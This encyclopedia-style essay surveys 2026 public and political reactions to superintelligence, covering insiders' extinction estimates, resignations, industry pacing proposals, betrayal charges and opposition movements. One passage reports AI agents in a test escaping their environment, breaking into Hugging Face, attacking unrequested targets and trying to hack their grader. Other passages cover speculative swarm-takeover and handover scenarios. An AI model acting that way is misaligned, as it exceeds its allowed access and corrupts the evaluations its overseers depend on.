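# Public and Political Reactions to the Prospect of Superintelligence: Backlash, Moral Panic and the Charge of Betrayal

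## What superintelligence is and how the public came to argue about it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. No such system exists yet, but several companies are openly trying to build one, and some of the people working on it say it could kill everyone. For about a decade, mostly researchers and a few philosophers discussed the subject. By September 2026 it had reached the US Senate and the White House, and a very large audience was asking why the companies were still trying to build superintelligence.

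### The terms

The fear is about superintelligence in the strict sense, but two looser usages can obscure this. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower threshold. OpenAI uses the term for AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including government chatbots. He has told federal agencies to do the same, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

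Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable AI models. People worry less about the models these companies sell today than about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. As long as humans do the research, their working speed limits how fast models improve. Once a model can do much of it, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and staff have less time to check a more capable system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that this process has begun across the industry, including at his own company, and that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026.

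The staff are checking for alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what its makers intend. Nobody knows how to ensure this for a system much more capable than its makers.

The term "p(doom)" informally refers to a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In practice, the figures refer to different outcomes. Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% is for AI destroying the world, while Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which could include much less severe outcomes. Few of the figures come with a date, so two people who both say 20% may be predicting different outcomes over different periods. The estimates also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun below the odds of a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who won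 a Nobel prize for work underlying modern AI, says 10% to 20%, but adds that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

### From the first warnings to the spring of 2026

Warnings about superintelligence predate today's AI products. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people would find it very hard to stop a machine much cleverer than themselves if its goals differed from theirs. That December, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 a large group of researchers signed an open letter calling for more work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. A month later Sam Altman, who would co-found OpenAI that year, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

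Unlike the 2015 letter, a second letter in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, called on labs to stop some of their work. It asked them to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months, but none did. A one-sentence statement in May 2023, whose signatories included the heads of several leading labs, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A new statement in October 2025 went further than the call for a pause. It called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Amodei now thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because people could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones then available. He compares studying those models for that purpose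 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Meanwhile, individual researchers were leaving the labs and saying why. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned a year later with a post complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Each departure was big news, but the public response was modest. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million.

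Opinion soured in the spring of 2026 over data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers showed a roughly even three-way split giving way to majority opposition in February and March. People complained about electricity bills and nearby construction, and hardly anyone at planning meetings was talking about recursive self-improvement. Still, the labs now faced a public that already distrusted them, whereas most of Hinton's listeners in 2023 had not.

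An incident over the summer illustrated the technical worry. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, a swarm of them attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The economic damage was minimal. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary.

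### September 2026

On Thursday 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which prompted some industry leaders to talk of AGI having arrived. On Sunday the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On Tuesday 8 September OpenAI disclosed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The same day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" in the administration's response to talk of slowing down.

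That evening Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text, and had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a thread of seven posts on X, he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

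Within days the first post had more than 110 million views, some eighteen times Leike's total. Coxon was an odd candidate for this. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His fear was about what comes next, since people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". On the other hand he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made it harder to accuse him of talking up the stock. (He still held equity in OpenAI.)

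The resignation caused alarm after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning, replied to it. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His estimate concerned future systems, and he called the risk from existing models "low". Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* included that qualification, but most other coverage left it out. A colleague, Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him the next morning. On Wednesday Paul Christiano,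 a former head of alignment at OpenAI who was then joining its board, wrote that if anyone built superintelligence without much better alignment, he expected humanity to lose control of it permanently.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

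Coxon's thread also illustrates a frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that picks out a problem, a cause, someone to blame and a remedy. In the thread, the problem is a technology that may kill everyone, the cause is a race to build it, and the blame falls on two named companies whose staff know the danger. The remedy is the least developed part. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon never said what people were supposed to do. In one tentative clause of his sixth post, he had suggested a possible "temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which the software blogger paddo (2026) quotes in *I Agree With Jacob*, but few people seem to have noticed it.

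Amodei answered on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The essay's two reasons for slowing down are the speed-up from AI that builds AI and the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, to verify that the labs keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for other labs. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two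 could greatly reduce the danger.

But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He and Coxon shared a diagnosis, but Coxon concluded that a ban might be needed, while he wanted the same project to continue more slowly, with inspectors on site. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia played the danger down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the admission that a commercial race makes things worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that the man proposing to set the pace was running the company in the lead.

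The White House meeting took place on Tuesday 29 September, the day after OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would profit from it. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, reported that he said that morning he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. Over lunch he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep the models from breaking into other people's systems, use an independent external auditor, and have a board committee read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. According to Rugaber,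 Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the text left room for turning these steps into law later, but none of the steps they describe limits how fast a company may develop AI. Amodei signed, and told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

In November Amodei said that Anthropic itself would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making its successors more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) responded to the new offer by revising the slower speed to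 85.

### Why a routine number sounded like a confession

Inside a lab, Hubinger's 10% was unremarkable. It is a degree of belief about an unprecedented event, not a rate calculated from past cases. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes such a figure as possible shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People who have exchanged these estimates for years consider 10% moderate, and stating it is a way for them to be candid about how little anyone knows.

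Most people have met numbers like this only in fields with rules about how to act on them. When an engineer gives the odds that an aircraft will crash, the figure rests on testing, and at anything near one in ten the aircraft stays on the ground. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe. Readers with that background will assume that a person who believes the number stops work, but Hubinger was still working and never said in his post that such a person would stop.

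The speaker's position also affected how people understood the estimate. When Hinton gave much the same odds after leaving Google, people took it as a warning about what others might do. Hubinger worked for the company building the technology, and his estimate came with the remark that there was no plan, so people took it as a statement about his own side's conduct. A few hours earlier, Coxon had claimed that insiders hide their fear, which made Hubinger's candour look like an accidental admission of what they privately thought. Some outsiders went further, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, who titled his response with the charge that Anthropic had just threatened to kill billions of people.

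This confession revealed nothing hidden, though. In 2025 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* had already printed Amodei's range of 10% to 25% and asked whether readers would board a plane at those odds, and there was no comparable outcry. The aeroplane comparison explains why the number shocks anyone who considers it, but not why so many people did so in one particular week. Lichtenberg offers two complementary explanations. One is the data-centre backlash, which had created an audience ready to think badly of the industry. The other is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 110 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

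Much therefore depends on how one interprets Hubinger's post. Those who accuse the builders of betraying humanity read it as an admission that people who think they may kill everyone have decided, without asking, to carry on. The builders answer that others will build superintelligence whether or not they do, and that it is safer with cautious people in the lead. The Trump administration and its allies consider slowing down disloyal because it would hand the lead to China. Some observers see a moral panic, in which hostility towards a group cast as a threat surges out of proportion to the danger. Others see talk of extinction as a sales pitch that advertises the product's power and invites rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

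## The charge that AI builders are betraying humanity

Most of the people who accuse AI builders of betrayal make only part of the argument. At its strongest it has five premises:

1. The builders say that their technology may kill everyone, or cost most people their livelihoods.
2. They are building it anyway.
3. They gain from it.
4. Nobody else consented.
5. Some of them do not put humanity first.

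AI builders who believe their work may kill everyone and carry on look reckless, and what they stand to gain gives them a motive. The lack of public consent supports a separate charge of usurpation, that a few companies have taken a decision that belonged to the public. Neither charge amounts to betrayal, because a traitor belongs to a group, owes it loyalty and knowingly sides against it. A drunk driver endangers pedestrians without betraying them, and a colonel who seizes power may sincerely think he is saving the country. Only the claim that some builders do not put humanity first comes close to a charge of betrayal, and it applies to the fewest people and has the weakest evidence.

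### Recklessness

Lawyers call a person careless for failing to notice a risk, and reckless for seeing it and going ahead without a good enough reason. The builders' own risk estimates therefore matter a great deal to their accusers. After Evan Hubinger's post, Anthropic could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. The estimate of more than 10% was his own, but he had written "we", and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* presented the warning as his company's view.

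Insiders also predict lesser harms. The writer Jasmine Sun began a New York Times essay by saying that most people she knows in AI think the median person is "screwed". When 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, interviewed her, the interviewer took this to cover anything from lost jobs to threats to humanity.

In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, the philosopher and journalist Émile Torres uses an analogy to accuse AI companies of recklessness. If a fertiliser company in Toronto announced that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America, the authorities would rush to arrest its chief executive. Torres thinks a sane society would likewise shut the AI companies down and put their leaders on trial for "placing the human species in imminent mortal danger". Torres overstates one piece of evidence by treating Dario Amodei's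 25% as the chance that everyone dies. But the argument would still hold at a much lower figure, since nobody would let a fertiliser company run even a 1% risk of killing everyone on a continent.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar charge, even though he thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls the way a hacking test was conducted "negligent" and compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest.

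The builders also profit from AI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market launch ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Most reckless people gain something from what they do, so profit does not turn recklessness into betrayal, but it does make the builders poor judges of whether the risk is worth taking.

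The charge fails if the builders have a good enough reason for taking the risk. A surgeon can justify an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patients would die without it. The builders argue that they have such a reason, because someone less careful would otherwise build superintelligence. Whether they are reckless depends largely on whether that is true and whether their participation makes the outcome safer.

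### Deciding for everyone else

Torres's main complaint is that the AI companies, unlike a surgeon, never asked for consent first. Torres calls it "a form of tyranny" that nobody gets a vote on whether superintelligence should arrive, even though the companies speak warmly of democracy and Amodei promises a renaissance of it once superintelligence is here.

Sam Altman made the same point in a 2016 interview with The New Yorker, which Torres quotes. Altman said OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were not involved, he would be asking why these people "get to decide what happens to me". OpenAI never set up such a board. The board Torres describes consists mostly of current and former executives, plus a retired general and a computer scientist.

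Torres attributes the companies' indifference to ideology. With the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of beliefs, from transhumanism to longtermism, that supposedly drives AI executives to seek a future of uploaded minds and space colonies. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on the label, because a company run by people with ordinary ambitions would have the same duty to ask before risking everyone's lives.

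In *Building an unpopular world*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) extends the complaint to futures in which superintelligence is safe. Teslo reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about outcomes that the labs would count as success. It found that 65% opposed a world without work and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. People therefore face what the builders themselves estimate to be a risk of extinction, for an outcome that most of them do not want. Teslo considers it unfair for something so momentous to be "foisted upon the rest of humanity".

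Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) is chiefly a defence of self-determination. It begins with a remark by someone building AI at a big lab, who expected humanity to end up under the permanent rule of a benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it much better than everyone dying. Others in San Francisco favour a handover, in which humans deliberately give AI lasting authority over society's major decisions. Teslo objects that people would then be comfortable inhabitants of a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide", and cannot see where most of humanity would have agreed to this. The evidence is anecdotal, and Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks. Teslo also writes that most of these people want humanity to survive. If so, they could take the decision away from everyone else while sincerely trying to look after them.

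Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, makes the same complaint in populist terms. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), an interview by the technology writer Jon Stokes, he asked "Who decides what direction we go?" and whether "the tech bros" or the American people were going to "run the deal".

Companies do not normally ask the public to vote before they invent something, and AI has many willing customers. Stokes, who builds AI products, points to the hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT. But people who use a chatbot have not agreed to superintelligence, and the danger is just as great for people who have never used one. A stronger objection to the charge is that governments could stop the companies and have chosen not to. The Trump administration considered the case for a pause in September and rejected it, so Americans who wanted one have a complaint against their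 elected government as well as against the labs. People in other countries had no vote over the US government or the labs.

### Loyalty to the species, from Butler to de Garis

The idea that people owe loyalty to their species against machines is much older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler applied *On the Origin of Species*, which had come out less than four years before, to engines and watches. He observed that machines were developing far faster than any animal, and that humans were breeding and improving them. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors, and would one day be to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He thought the machines would probably treat them well.

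Butler nevertheless called for war to the death against machines, writing that "the well-wisher of his species" should destroy every one of them. The phrase seems to imply that anyone who spares machines is disloyal to humanity. But in his account people drift into servitude through convenience, and everyone who oils an engine helps, so he did not single out any traitors. It is also unclear how seriously he meant the call to destroy machines, because two years later he published a piece arguing that they are extensions of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he imagined a country that had destroyed its advanced machinery after a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that killed half the population.

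Hugo de Garis, a physicist who worked on building artificial brains, predicted a real war of this kind in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. De Garis expected the question of whether to build artilects to dominate this century's politics and divide humanity into two camps. "Terrans" would kill to keep humans the dominant species. "Cosmists" would see building artilects as almost a religious duty, and would accept the risk that the artilects might exterminate everyone. He thought the two sides would fight with late-21st-century weapons and billions of people would die. The writer Joe Allen retells the book in *Countdown to Gigadeath* on joebot.xyz.

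In this story, humans start killing each other before any machine has harmed them. The Terrans' enemies are other humans who have knowingly put something else above humanity's survival. The charge of treachery fits them much better than it fits the people in Butler's account, who oil their engines without thinking about what they are serving. De Garis himself sided with the Cosmists, and said he hoped that at least part of humanity would "go Cosmist" and build "truly godlike artilects".

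### Who fails to put humanity first?

In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, told Canadian parliamentarians that some builders think somebody else will build superintelligence if they do not. He also cited the desire to make a great deal of money, and said that some want AI to replace humanity, which they see as the natural next step in evolution. Wanting humanity replaced would be disloyal, while someone with only the first two motives may be reckless or greedy.

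That wish is called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The accusers can quote prominent people in technology. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training method called reinforcement learning, said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

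In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres separates the belief that digital beings *will* replace humans from the belief that they *should*. Torres thinks almost everyone in Silicon Valley holds the first belief and many hold the second. Only the second could be disloyal, but it can be hard to tell which one a person means. Elon Musk, for example, could have been boasting or lamenting when he wrote that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one.

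Torres also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike minds that cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky added that people do not face this choice today. To support a charge of betrayal, an accuser needs someone who has the attitude Torres objects to and is also building superintelligence. Yudkowsky has the attitude, but he is among the best-known opponents of building superintelligence. Most of the people building it do not have that attitude.

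Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, tries to show that the labs are full of such people, or close to it. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) came out the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AIs can feel, can be much happier than humans, and need less energy for the same amount of happiness, then the way to produce the most wellbeing is to give them everything. Hendrycks cites a paper in which the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, a share he compares to a terrarium.

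Hendrycks also points out that many senior people at Anthropic, and the people leading alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the available resources. He describes the movement as aligned with utilitarianism. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and a chance at happiness on a cosmic scale. In one of his scenarios, the public votes to keep humans in charge permanently. Utilitarians who consider this a terrible waste might then release AIs capable of taking over, accepting some risk of extinction. He therefore calls utilitarian influence in the labs an "insider threat", a security term for a trusted person who harms an organisation from within. He suggests that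 the US government should block that influence once AI can do more of the research.

Hendrycks has made the most careful case that AI builders are disloyal to humanity, but it rests on a prediction about how people would behave in a dilemma they have never faced. Even committed utilitarians often don't follow their theory to its most extreme conclusions. Much of his evidence about individuals is biographical, such as who shared a house with Amodei in 2016 and who married whom. For the wider industry, he relies on the researcher Andrew Critch, who guesses that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive.

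Calling someone disloyal to humanity also assumes that humans owe their species loyalty, which a thorough utilitarian denies. Hendrycks points out that most people find the utilitarian conclusion appalling, but slave owners also disliked the conclusion that impartial morality required them to free their slaves. He recommends an alternative he calls Eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely one is connected to them. That favours humans over AIs, but the same rule might excuse favouring one's own race over another. Still, he has identified a problem that the builders' good intentions do not settle, because a person who would side with humanity only while a utilitarian calculation favoured it is not loyal in the ordinary sense.

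In Bannon's view, AI builders are betraying God. He sees AI as part of transhumanism, the project of using technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits, which he considers blasphemous because humans are doing what belongs to the Holy Spirit. "We are summoning the demon," he told Stokes. Rachel Bovard, another conservative critic, traces transhumanism back to the serpent in Eden, who promised Eve that she and Adam would be as gods. On this view the builders would be guilty even if all went well and people lived happily forever inside a computer. But Bovard supports AI in medicine and transport and wants the United States to stay ahead in it, so her objection is to transhumanism rather than to AI itself. Stokes, a Christian who does not believe superintelligence is coming, says the talk of demons reminds him of boys telling ghost stories round a campfire.

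### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, although the company warns that such AI could escape human control and leave too much power with too few people. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

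Constantin (2026) summarised the center's specific complaints in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The center accused Anthropic of pitching recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. It also objected that the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hendrycks, Torres and Joe Allen also signed it.

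Most of this amounts to recklessness and a grab for power. The complaint about branding describes a more ordinary betrayal. Someone who took a job at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because of its promise to pause has reason to feel betrayed if the company later withdrew the promise. But the company would have betrayed the people who trusted it, not humanity as a whole. The statement singles out Anthropic, even though its preamble acknowledges that the company's rivals are racing too, because Anthropic had presented itself as the safe lab and so had more trust to break.

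The signatories do not accuse Anthropic of wanting to replace humanity, and Guillaume Verdon's presence among them may be one reason. Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded the accelerationist movement, whose followers want AI built as fast as possible. Ten weeks earlier, Hendrycks had quoted him in *Suicidal Compassion* as an example of a successionist, for writing that staying anchored to the human form was "counter-productive". It would have been odd for Verdon to sign a statement accusing Anthropic of disloyalty to the species. Hendrycks said that coalition members "disagree on almost everything", and they could agree about Anthropic's conduct without agreeing that humanity should come first. The phrase about the greater good is the closest the statement comes to Hendrycks's essay.

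### The Tao Lin interview

In the same month, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team. Lin said it was very likely that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, reported Lin's prediction that people would lose their jobs, move briefly into new ones, and then depend on the state with no hope of working again. Lin put the chance of AI taking over at less than 50%. He also wanted to tell people that AI would soon be able to "defeat you, personally".

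The interviewer said this would make people angry. Lin agreed, saying, "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI." But the anger did not seem to worry him much. "We live in a bubble," he said. "I won't meet those people." Teslo, who quotes the exchange, notes that Lin spoke with as little emotion as someone reporting the weather. The clip spread widely on X.

No other single exhibit covers so much of the betrayal argument. In a few sentences, an insider had predicted ruin for nearly everyone, counted himself among those causing it and explained why he would not have to face the people ruined. Wilkins added a financial motive, pointing out that Anthropic pays employees partly in shares and was about to go public. The company's filings do not show what Lin himself owns.

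However, it does not show that Lin has sided against humanity. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) reported that he was giving a personal forecast, not Anthropic's position, and that he put the chance of AI eventually sidelining humanity at 20%. He also urged companies to cut the pace of their research to a quarter, which someone indifferent to other people would have little reason to do. Teslo allows that Lin's remark about the bubble could sound callous, but also attributes it to a small group of like-minded people working at the frontier and talking mostly to each other. An accuser could reply that Lin still works on AI, which is a fair point about recklessness but does not show betrayal.

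### Who says "traitor"?

Hardly any of the prominent critics call AI builders traitors. The words "traitor" and "treason" do not appear in Hendrycks's essay, Torres's two essays, Bannon's interview with Stokes or the statement against Anthropic. The nearest equivalent is Hendrycks's "insider threat", which describes a trusted person who does harm from inside a group. He applies it to the influence of utilitarianism, and adds that not all utilitarians are bad people.

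Other harsh accusations are about harm or recklessness rather than betrayal. Torres applies the risk scholar Luke Kemp's phrase "Agents of Doom" to companies like OpenAI. Osterhout (2026) used the headline *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* a week after Coxon resigned. Both labels describe the harm the builders may do but leave open whose side they are on. Coxon accused the labs of recklessness, saying they were gambling with people's lives.

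These few texts are all by named authors, so they don't show how often anonymous social media users call AI builders traitors, which remains unknown. Published critics may avoid the word partly because treason is a crime against a state, and no state has a law against betraying humanity. Torres does want the chief executives taken to court, but for endangering people.

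## The movements that oppose superintelligence

At the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described AI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He later signed a much milder declaration on AI alongside union leaders, progressive Democrats and Barack Obama's former national security adviser. People organising against superintelligence often have little else in common and want similar things for different reasons.

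### The populist right

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke at the same conference against transhumanism, which he saw as contempt for ordinary people. According to *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025), he argued that a project to overcome common limits and common weaknesses ends in "replacing common people". He also predicted a caste system in which truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals lose their work to machines, while the "tech barons" who built the machines grow more powerful than ever (UnHerd, 2025).

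Hawley does not want to get rid of AI. According to Tony's Kansas City's *Show-Me Senator Hawley Fighting AI* (2026), he called it a tool "that can be used for good or for ill" in a June 2026 op-ed and objected to letting venture capitalists and engineers in Palo Alto decide which. That month he also attacked large AI companies at the closed national convention of the Teamsters, a union best known for its truck drivers. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) treated the invitation as a sign that organised labour no longer reliably supports the left.

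Steve Bannon supports prohibiting superintelligence. He told Blaze Media that AI is "the central issue of our time" and dismissed the right's other quarrels as a "high school cafeteria".

Their party is divided. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that on the day of Hawley's speech, the heads of the big technology companies were down the street with President Trump, and Sam Altman thanked him for being so "pro-business, pro-innovation". Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) describes a split between humanists and transhumanists, and puts Vice-President JD Vance with the transhumanists. The essay is fiercely anti-tech, but it concedes that nobody can stop AI and that the most to hope for is to limit the damage.

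### The left and the unions

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centres until AI was safe, workers shared in the gains, and AI stopped pushing up electricity bills. In the announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders objects to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of humanity. Ocasio-Cortez spoke of "existential harm", but her examples were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, which people already complain about.

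On 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. His main reason was now loss of control. He and Casar pointed to AI agents that broke into other companies' systems over the summer, and to the labs' earlier promises to stop if their technology outran their safeguards. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, which the two compared to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports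 that the bill, when unveiled on 23 September, also included a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Unions became involved through their members' jobs. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, was working on "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools when she found that AI safety campaigners held similar views. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and National Nurses United have also joined campaigns. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has been less committed than early reports suggested. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) first listed it as a signatory of the 2026 declaration, but was later corrected to name the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

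### Churches, and a governor's argument from Genesis

Some evangelical leaders support a prohibition. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, wants AI tools that cure diseases but considers superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, has signed the same documents. Russell Moore asked in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Christianity Today, 2026) why nobody seems to care that the heads of the AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control.

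Pope Leo XIV has been gentler toward AI developers. In a post that Chronicles quotes, he wrote that innovation can be "a form of participation in the divine act of creation", and called on people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. His view is hard to reconcile with Bannon's charge of blasphemy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied to the post with a mocking meme, which he later deleted.

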